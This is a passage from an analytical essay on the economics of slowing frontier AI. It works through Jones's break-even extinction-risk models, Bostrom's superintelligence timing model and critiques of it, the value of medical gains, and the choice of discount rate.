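At 10 percent growth, the average American would consume about 50 times as much after 40 years. All of the evidence comes from people with today's incomes and goods, so it may be a poor guide to such a world. A rich person in 1870 might have thought that a bigger fortune could buy only more servants and horses, and would not have imagined antibiotics or air travel. If AI keeps inventing valuable goods, the value of extra money might fall much more slowly than it would if people could only buy more of what they already have.

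Some evidence supports this. According to *GATE*, Havránek and colleagues found that people shift consumption over time more readily in richer countries, and that the elasticity rises by roughly 0.13 for each doubling of income per person. If that trend continued from the American average, γ would drop below 1 at about nine times today's income, and welfare would have no ceiling. But people in rich countries may find it easier to shift their spending because they have savings accounts and shares, rather than because they value money differently. *GATE* uses a constant γ of about 1.5.

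Studies disagree about whether attitudes to risk shift as people's wealth changes. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) concludes that the more recent and better-supported studies find no change, while *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* cites work in which people put a larger share of their money into risky assets as they get richer. None of these studies includes anyone whose wealth rose 50-fold.

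One reply is that economists already have evidence about a 50-fold difference in living standards, because Americans are about that much richer than people in the poorest countries, as Jones notes. Americans also have many goods that didn't exist when their ancestors were that poor. Growth statistics are supposed to include the value of new goods, so a 50-fold rise in consumption allows for many inventions. And the inventions people most hope for from AI are cures, which economists can count separately as longer lives.

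This reply answers only part of the objection. The formula gives odd results for poor countries, which suggests that a single γ can't cover such a wide range of incomes. At γ = 2, with ū at 7, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means billions of people would be better off dead. The threshold falls to about $1,000 at γ = 1.25 and $100 at γ = 1. Either γ is well below 2 at low incomes, or a value of ū chosen for Americans doesn't suit everyone else.

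Even a large error about γ at very high incomes has little effect on the total gain from a 50-fold rise in consumption. Suppose γ is 1.5 up to ten times today's consumption and 1 beyond that. The rise then adds 1.88 units of utility, compared with 1.72 if γ stays at 1.5 throughout. The difference matters only over a very long time.

### The value of a five-year delay

A five-year delay to 10 percent growth multiplies consumption by e^(−0.4), leaving it 33 percent lower from then on. Under log utility, the loss is 0.4 units of utility a year for as long as growth continues, or a fifteenth of what a year of life is worth today. If existing AI keeps growth at 4 percent during the delay, the loss is 0.3 units a year.

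At γ = 2 the loss is about 0.49 divided by what consumption would have been without the delay, so it shrinks as people get richer:

| Utility lost per person per year | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| After 10 years | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| After 20 years | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| After 40 years | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
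| After 100 years | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| Total over all time | no limit | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The totals ignore discounting and assume that growth never stops. They are finite for γ above 1 because the delay makes people reach each level of consumption at most four years late. The total loss is therefore at most four years times the gap between today's welfare and the ceiling, or 4/(γ − 1) units. At γ = 2, that is at most 4 units over all of history, less than the 6 units that one person gets from a year of life today. At γ = 1, the loss grows by 6 units every 15 years without end.

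If γ falls from 1.5 to 1 once people are ten times as rich as today, the yearly loss stops shrinking at about 0.13 units, so the total grows without limit. Whether a delay does lasting harm to distant generations therefore depends on γ at incomes that no study has observed. The loss over the next 20 years is much less uncertain, since it stays between about 0.16 and 0.4 units a year for any γ from 1 to 1.5.

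The loss also shrinks faster when AI brings more growth. At γ = 2, it halves each time consumption doubles, so it shrinks about five times as fast at 10 percent growth as at 2 percent. A forecaster who expects very fast growth therefore has less reason to worry about the distant effects of a delay than the size of the forecast suggests.

These figures are for the average American. At γ = 1, someone who consumes $4,000 a year also loses 0.4 units from a 33 percent cut. At γ = 2, that person loses ten times as much as the American (1.8 units in the tenth year, compared with 0.18). A high γ makes a delay nearly harmless to people who will soon be rich but much worse for people who are still poor, if growth from AI would have reached them.

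## Weigh faster growth against a chance of extinction

A delay would certainly lose people 0.3 or 0.4 units of utility a year, while dying would lose them 6 units a year but is only a possibility. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, first circulated in 2023) uses two models to calculate the chance of extinction at which these losses balance. The results below leave out any cures that AI might bring and consider no catastrophe other than extinction.

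### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, people can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year it runs, it has a chance δ of killing everyone. They choose how many years, *T*, to run it before switching it off, which ends both the growth and the danger. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive on the first day.

The *N* people alive then survive with probability e^(−δ*T*), and if they do, each consumes *c* = c₀e^(*gT*) a year from then on, where c₀ is today's consumption. An endless stream of utility u(*c*), discounted at a rate ρ, is worth u(*c*)/ρ. Expected welfare is therefore:

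e^(−δ*T*) × *N* × u(*c*)/ρ

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*. That adds *g* × *c* × u′(*c*) to yearly utility, where u′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(*c*) altogether. People should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when δ × u(*c*) = *g* × *c* × u′(*c*). The value of a year of life, v(*c*), is u(*c*) divided by *c* × u′(*c*), so the condition becomes:

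v(*c*) = *g*/δ

The discount rate cancels out along with population, as Markus' Academy (2023) notes in its summary of a lecture by Jones.

A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American today, and the figure rises as people get richer. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, a year of life is worth v(*c*) years of consumption, where v(*c*) is 6 + log *c* at γ = 1 and 7*c* − 1 at γ = 2. If growth is 10 percent and the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent, people should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. Consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach that point at γ = 1 (log *c* = 4), but only 57 percent at γ = 2 (7*c* = 11).

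| γ | Annual risk | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | unchanged | 0% |

American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Someone with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for an increase three times as large.

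At an annual risk of 2 percent, the same person should never switch the AI on, because the ratio *g*/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. For every γ, running the AI stops being worthwhile at an annual risk of 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent. The optimal running time falls steeply but continuously as the risk rises toward that threshold. At 1.5 percent, someone with log utility should run the AI for almost seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

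Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". At γ = 1, the results depend heavily on the annual risk, and oddly, a safer AI leads people to accept more danger in total. At an annual risk of 0.1 percent, they should run it for 940 years and accept a 61 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the total risk they accept never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the annual risk. Someone who doesn't know the annual risk can therefore learn something from the model at γ = 2, but very little at γ = 1.

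The first model also makes AI look too attractive because it assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Suppose that baseline growth of 2 percent continues whenever the AI is off, and that people discount future welfare at 2 percent a year. The AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve anyway. At γ = 1, the condition for stopping becomes 7 + log *c* = 8, where the extra 1 on the left is the value of future baseline growth. People should run the AI for 10 years rather than 40, at a total risk of about 10 percent rather than 33. At γ = 1.25 or above, they shouldn't run it at all if the annual risk is 1 percent. The highest annual risk at which they should start is 0.8 percent at γ = 1.5 and 0.6 percent at γ = 2.

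### A single gamble

Jones's second model includes baseline growth and doesn't need an annual risk. People decide once whether to adopt AI. If they do, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise growth is 10 percent a year for ever. In October 2025, Jones called this the Oppenheimer Question, after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The model gives the break-even risk, δ*, below which people should adopt the AI:

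δ* = 1 − (value of the future without AI)/(value of the future with AI, if people survive)

At γ = 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Jones's assumptions about time preference, births and deaths amount to discounting at 2 percent a year, so a future with growth *g* is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*). That comes to 325 units at 2 percent growth and 341.7 units at 10 percent. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Growing five times as fast raises the value of the future by only about 5 percent, because most of that value comes from being alive at today's standard of living.

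Jones gives the break-even risk for γ of 1.01, 2 and 3, both with 10 percent growth and with an immediate jump to infinite consumption. The other figures in this table come from the same formula.

| γ | AI raises growth to 2.5% | To 4% | To 10% | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3.4% | 12% | 35% | 93% |
| 1.25 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 17% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
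| 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The best evidence on γ points to values between 1.25 and 1.5, which lie between Jones's first two cases. In that range, 10 percent growth justifies a 10 to 17 percent risk of extinction. This is much higher than the 2 to 5 percent in the paper, but far below one in three. (Jones's 2025 slides give 2 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3, but that fits only γ = 3.) Cowen's forecast of 2.5 percent growth would justify a risk of about 2 percent.

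### Why infinite consumption adds so little

When γ is above 1, utility can't exceed ū, so a future of infinite consumption is worth ū for each year that people live. Putting that into the formula for δ* and rearranging gives a product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × v(c₀)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × g₀/r)

Here g₀ is baseline growth and *r* is the 2 percent discount rate. The first fraction is the share of the maximum utility that people don't yet have. At γ = 2, the average American already has 6 units out of a possible 7, so the missing share is 1/7. The second fraction is how much of that gap would remain under baseline growth, averaged over the discounted future. With growth and discounting both at 2 percent, it is 1/2. Multiplying the two fractions gives 1/14, so infinite consumption is worth an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent. At γ = 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, which gives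 2.6 percent.

Log utility (γ = 1) has no maximum, so infinite consumption would bring infinite utility. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would be worth more than any finite future, which implies that people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics concentrates on γ above 1. Anyone who defends AI because it might bring unlimited wealth is assuming that γ is 1 or less at incomes nobody has ever had.

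### Rich and poor

In the first model, everyone with the same γ should want to stop the AI at the same level of consumption, where v(*c*) = *g*/δ. With 10 percent growth and an annual risk of 1 percent, that level is about $63,000 a year at γ = 2. Someone consuming $30,000 a year should want the AI to run until they reach that level, while someone consuming $80,000 should want it off already. This is because poorer people gain more utility from the same percentage rise in consumption and have less utility to lose by dying.

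The second model gives a similar pattern. These are the break-even risks if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent:

| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 39% | 15% | 10% |
| $40,000 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 7% | 2.4% |
| $200,000 | 32% | 4% | 1.0% |

At γ = 2, the calculation can't go much lower than $20,000, because below about $11,400 the formula values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones points out that this makes no sense, since people have to be alive to consume anything. So the model supports a claim about people on modest incomes better than one about the very poor, whom the claim is usually meant to help.

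If rich countries decide by their own preferences alone, they will slow AI more than poorer countries would like. According to SIEPR, Jones's reason is that extra money does more for the poor than for the rich. But this argument assumes that everyone gets the same growth. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent in the United States but only to 3 percent in a country where people consume $20,000 a year. At γ = 2, the break-even risk is about 3 percent in that country, compared with 4.9 percent in the United States. If the country gets no extra growth, its break-even risk is zero, because its people would bear the danger without any gain. A government that opposes a slowdown for the sake of the world's poor therefore needs a reason to expect that the poor will share in the gains.

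Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may also have an unusually high tolerance for risk, and *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide for everyone. But in these models, greater wealth makes people less willing to risk extinction for faster growth. To someone who has log utility and consumes $40 million a year, a year of life is worth about 13 years of consumption. That person should refuse a 1 percent annual risk of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. If very rich founders press ahead anyway, it may not be because they like risk. They may think the danger is smaller, or expect a rival to build the AI if they don't. Jones also points out that AI companies don't bear the full cost of the danger they create for others.

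### What it means to lose everything

Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, which doesn't by itself affect the result because only the gap in utility between living and dying matters. Jones bases the size of that gap on a year of life being worth 6 years of consumption. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses values of up to $1.5 million for a year of life, or about 37 years of consumption. With that figure, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth falls from 36 to 9 percent at γ = 1, and from 4.9 to 0.9 percent at γ = 2.

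*The Economics of p(doom)* reports far lower break-even risks than Jones does. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risk is 45 percent at γ = 1, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. (The paper's text misstates the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent.) On these numbers, someone with γ = 2 should turn down 30 percent growth, among the fastest anyone has forecast, if it came with a 1-in-50,000 chance of extinction.

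These low figures come mainly from how the paper values life. It sets utility at zero when consumption falls to the minimum needed to survive, rather than fitting utility to what people pay for safety. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at less than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. If the minimum were a fiftieth of today's consumption, or $800 a year, the break-even risks would be about 9 percent at γ = 1.5 and 1 percent at γ = 2. Jones's method is better here because it rests on choices people actually make, even if those choices involve much smaller risks.

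A catastrophe could also leave people alive but permanently under the control of AI. If their future were half as good as a future without AI, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would be about 9 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for extinction. If they would be better off dead, the break-even risk would be below 4.9 percent.

In Jones's models, extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, but *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason to think it is worse. A population can make up for individual deaths by having more children, but it can't recover from extinction. If extinction adds a loss equal to the entire value of the future without AI, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth falls from 36 to 22 percent at γ = 1, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent at γ = 2.

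### Growth that starts late or ends early

Ten percent growth forever is a generous assumption. In the weak-links model, AI might raise output only 3.6-fold, so the economy would grow at 10 percent for 16 years and then return to 2 percent. The boom might also take a long time to arrive, since growth speeds up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, as Jones wrote in 2026. The table shows the break-even risk in each case if people have to take the gamble today.

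| Growth of 10 percent | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts now and never ends | 36% | 17% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Starts now and ends after 16 years | 14% | 10% | 7% | 4.2% |
| Starts in 20 years and never ends | 28% | 11% | 6% | 2.3% |

An early end to the boom matters most at γ = 1, where distant growth is worth as much as growth today. At γ = 2, it hardly matters, because people get most of the benefit in the first few years. A late start does more harm at γ = 2, because baseline growth has already made people richer by the time the boom arrives. If γ is well above 1, the date when AI begins to raise living standards therefore matters more than how rich it eventually makes people.

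The danger might come late too. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an AI that serves people well for 50 years and then kills them. At γ = 1.5, with the same growth and discounting as before, people should accept a 1.2 percent chance of this, over four times the risk of immediate death they should accept. The paper also considers a danger that keeps rising as the economy grows. Faster growth then increases both the danger and the benefit, and at γ = 1.5 or above people should accept almost none of this danger.

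### If AI changes how many people there are

Population cancels out of Jones's first model only because AI doesn't change it unless it causes extinction. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, asks what happens if AI also makes the population grow faster, through more births or through digital minds that count as people. Jones's second model adds up everyone's utility, so a larger population is worth proportionally more. In the version that harsimony started from, AI halves the death rate and the acceptable risk of extinction is 30 percent. That risk rises to 52 percent if AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. It keeps rising with population growth, and reaches 100 percent as that growth approaches the discount rate.

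harsimony considers this reckless and tries two formulas in which extra people add less value as the population gets larger. With the logarithm of population, the acceptable risk is 36 percent. With a formula that levels off faster, like utility with γ above 1, it is 8 percent. The 36 percent deserves little weight, because harsimony simplifies the algebra by setting today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population has no more value than an extinct one, and everything worth having lies in future growth. Starting from the real population of billions would lower the acceptable risk a great deal. The 8 percent does use the real population. It is close to the 7.1 percent that Jones finds for infinite consumption alone at γ = 2, so under that formula the extra people hardly matter.

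harsimony also asks what happens to a society that faces several gambles instead of one. If it accepts a 4.9 percent risk at each of 14 turning points, it has about an even chance of surviving them all. At γ = 2, Jones's model offers some protection, because people who win a gamble become richer and should then refuse risks they once accepted. At γ = 1 there is very little protection, since the break-even risk only falls from 36 to 32 percent when consumption rises fivefold.

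### Waiting for a safer AI

Society could also adopt AI later, rather than now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the danger can still be reduced, and to apply calculations like these once it can't.

The second model extends easily to this case. Suppose that growth stays at 2 percent during a pause and that safety research cuts the one-time risk by a tenth of its remaining level each year. Another year of waiting makes the AI safer and puts off the danger by a year, but it also puts off the boom. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is above a certain level, which depends on γ:

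| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting while the risk is above | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Best length of pause if the risk starts at 10% | 5 years | 11 years | 15 years | 23 years |

All four of these levels are well below the break-even risks for 10 percent growth. At γ = 1.5, for example, the break-even risk is 10 percent, so a 5 percent risk is worth taking if the only alternative is to give up AI permanently. But waiting about seven years to bring the risk down to 2.4 percent is better still. The break-even risks from Jones's model compare AI only with a permanent ban, so they can't be used to show that a temporary slowdown is a mistake.

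The case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, and the figure of a tenth a year is as invented as Jones's annual risks. If research removes only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, waiting at γ = 1.5 is worthwhile only while the risk is above 4.4 percent. If the risk is already 1 percent, a pause isn't worthwhile at any γ in the table, even if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. But a frontier slowdown leaves existing AI in use, so waiting gives up less growth. If that keeps growth at 4 percent during the pause and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting at γ = 1.5 is worthwhile until the risk falls to 1.9 percent.

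## Add gains in health and lifespan

The break-even risks in the previous section only account for AI making people richer. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1 percent chance of extinction. But an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year would probably also find cures, and Jones shows that cures can change the result far more than income does.

### Why longer lives count for more

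An extra year of life, unlike extra consumption, doesn't lose value as people get richer. A lower death rate can also be compared directly with a risk of extinction, because both change a person's chance of being alive. In Jones's first model, someone with an ordinary death rate *m* and a yearly extinction risk δ survives *T* years with probability e^(−(δ+*m*)*T*), so survival depends only on the sum of δ and *m*. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and an AI halves it while adding a 0.5 percent yearly chance of extinction. Each person's chance of survival stays the same, so any growth makes them better off, whatever the value of γ.

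Jones calculates this effect with the second model, the single gamble. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Successful AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200. This lowers the discount rate in the formula from 2 to 1.5 percent, since more people live to enjoy each later year. At γ = 2, a future with 10 percent growth is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458 units, compared with 325 without AI. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

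Jones gives the break-even risks for growth alone and for both benefits together at γ = 2 and 3. The other figures here come from the same formula.

| γ | 10 percent growth only | Half the death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 59% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

The value of longer lives hardly depends on γ, unlike the value of growth, which depends on it enormously. So someone who doubts every estimate of γ can still say roughly what halving the death rate is worth.

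Two of Jones's assumptions raise these figures. One is that the birth rate stays constant when people live longer, so the population grows faster and part of the gain goes to people not yet born. With a birth rate of 1 percent a year, counting only people alive today lowers the 29 percent to about 22. The other is that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. If extinction adds a loss equal to the value of the future without AI, the 29 percent falls to 17.

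### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets much higher figures by counting years of life instead of income. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

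The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. The launch then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 years would become 60, and the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

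Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is far above Jones's 29 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes lives become 35 times as long while Jones assumes they double, and partly because Bostrom's simple model doesn't discount later years of life. Discounting those years at 3 percent, as Bostrom does in other versions, lowers his limit to 44 percent.

All of these limits are based only on the interests of people alive now. Bostrom calls this a *person-affecting* perspective and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. The restriction matters a great deal because even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays make extinction less likely, as Bostrom's 2003 paper showed.

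### How long to wait for safer surgery

Delaying the launch gives safety research time to reduce the risk, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. But for the average person, each year of waiting carries a roughly 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should wait as long as the risk of catastrophe is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent.

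These are some of the best waiting times, without discounting:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly. A short wait can therefore leave a lot of risk. In the second row, people who start with a 20 percent risk wait eight months and then launch with a risk of about 19 percent.

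In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the AI is built, when researchers can test the real system. The best plan is then often to build it quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as Bostrom puts it. A frontier slowdown that began today would instead put the delay before the AI is built. But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by becoming permanent.

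The best launch time also depends on how long a person has left to live. Under the same formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with 10 years left should wait until the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner.

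### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live

In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that an AI certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live 1,400 years would then pass Bostrom's test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would find that trade monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it risks extinction, whereas the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

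Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers are the same. Some people, he added, object to such unequal outcomes in themselves.

The reply is fair, but it makes the 97 percent figure much less useful in practice. If a rise in average life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, taking that risk needs some other justification. Jones's figures have the same weakness. At γ = 2, an AI certain to kill a random 28 percent of people comes out as worthwhile under the formula if the rest get 10 percent growth and lives of 200 years. Two totals are equal at the break-even risk, but people can have good reasons to refuse a gamble with a much lower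 risk.

### The people left out

Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Earlier in the same discussion, Bostrom had said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complex moral view, so its implications are worth finding out.

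The best delay is much longer if the model gives some weight to future generations. A reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and those making the sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

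The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model also ignores much of what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an ordinary person offered a life of 1,000 years would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because those who want a longer delay for their children's sake also want a shorter one for their parents' sake. But this argument covers only living relatives, and Häggström also cares about later generations.

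Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The surgery analogy has a flaw here, because a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar worry that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice no matter who makes it, which is true but doesn't settle who should make it.

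Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that this would follow if only existing people counted. Häggström fears that policymakers will act on the bold claim. The paper states its limits plainly, but people who share it can leave them out. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance but omits the warning that the analysis supports no particular policy.

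### Whether the cures would come

Jones and Bostrom assume the medical gains rather than predict them. Jones uses a halving of the death rate as an example, and Bostrom says he chose the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Jones's example is already very ambitious, since American life expectancy would take 1,000 years to rise by a century at the pace Clancy reports for recent decades, about 0.1 years per year.

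Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, life expectancy in Jones's model would rise from 100 to 111 years. At γ = 2, that gain alone would justify a 5 percent risk of extinction, about the same risk that permanent 10 percent growth would justify.

The results also depend on when the cures arrive. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to save few lives quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Yet in his models the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still have to manufacture and distribute the treatments. If the cures take 20 years to arrive, Jones's 29 percent falls to 23, and Bostrom's limit with 3 percent discounting falls from 44 to 21.

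The gain in average lifespan also depends on how many people get the cures. One commenter noted that Bostrom assumes everyone would live longer. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours.

Medicine might also advance without superintelligence, perhaps with help from narrow AI that a frontier slowdown would not restrict. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine has already lowered the death rate to that of a 20-year-old. A commenter complained that the paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as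 a reason for any pause to come late.

### Income and health compared

Suppose γ is 1.5 and launching frontier AI today carries a 10 percent chance of extinction. A policy delays the launch by five years, during which growth stays at 2 percent and the death rate at 1 percent. If AI would bring 10 percent growth and no medical gains, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk by about 2.9 points, nearly five times as much.

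Counting gains in health also shortens the best pause. In the previous section's example, where research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone with γ = 1.5 should wait 15 years for a 10 percent risk to fall far enough. If AI would also halve the death rate, the best pause is about 5 years.

If utility is bounded, the argument against slowing AI depends more on forecasts about medicine than on forecasts about GDP. The case for hurrying would be fairly weak if AI automated offices and factories but cured nothing, at least for people who are already comfortable. It would be much stronger if AI halved the death rate, even without adding to growth. Of the losses Krier listed, the deaths from late medical advances therefore matter most, and the lost compounding income matters more only if γ is close to 1.

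## Choose a discount rate and decide whose lives count

Most of the break-even risks so far assume that people discount future welfare at 2 percent a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a seventh as much as a year of life today, and a year of life 500 years from now counts for almost nothing. Lowering the rate can help either side of the argument, depending on γ and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

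### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

Economists have two separate reasons for discounting future goods, which the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, adds together:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which a dollar's worth of goods loses value because it comes later. Pure time preference, ρ, is the part that applies to welfare itself. The other part, γ*g*, comes from diminishing marginal utility when consumption grows at rate *g*.

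Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1.5. If consumption grows at 2 percent, *r* is 4 percent, and $1,000 in 20 years is worth about $450 today. If consumption grows at 10 percent, *r* is 16 percent, and the same $1,000 is worth $41. Fifteen of those 16 points come from the recipients being richer by then.

Losses measured in utility already reflect the fact that extra money matters less to richer people. At γ = 1.5, a five-year delay to 10 percent growth lowers a person's utility in the twentieth year by 0.16 units. Discounting that loss at 1 percent gives 0.13 units. Discounting it at 16 percent gives 0.007, a twentieth of the right answer, because the higher rate adjusts for wealth a second time.

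A similar mistake understates the value of survival. The average American today values a year of life at about $240,000, which comes to less than $10,000 when discounted at 16 percent for 20 years. But after 20 years of 10 percent growth, that American would consume about $296,000 a year and value a year of life at about $5.8 million. Discounted at the same 16 percent, that is $238,000, almost as much as a year of life is worth today.

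The Ramsey rule is also accurate only for small changes. It gives a present value of about $4,000 for the $97,000 that the delay costs in year 20, while the utility calculation gives $5,300. The utility figure is higher because the delay removes a third of consumption, and each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the one before. Working in utility throughout and choosing only ρ is safer.

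### Whether later welfare counts for less

The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern reached very different conclusions about climate policy largely because they discounted differently. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 percent, and Stern set it at 0.1 percent.

Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a 1992 essay that welfare should not count for less just because it comes later. If the future is uncertain or later generations will be richer, as defenders of discounting often say, they thought an analyst should allow for that directly, because neither uncertainty nor wealth corresponds exactly to the passage of time. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. Even at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, it counts for about 1,700.

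In the interview on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen added an example from physics. Astronauts who travel near the speed of light return in the distant future, although little time has passed for them. It would be absurd to care less about their lives because their ship was faster.

The main reply appeals to family ties. Mogensen points out in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that people may care more about a spouse than about a stranger without thinking that the stranger has a lower moral status. Similarly, a generation might favour its children over its grandchildren, and its grandchildren over more distant descendants. If concern halved with each 30-year generation, ρ would be about 2.3 percent.

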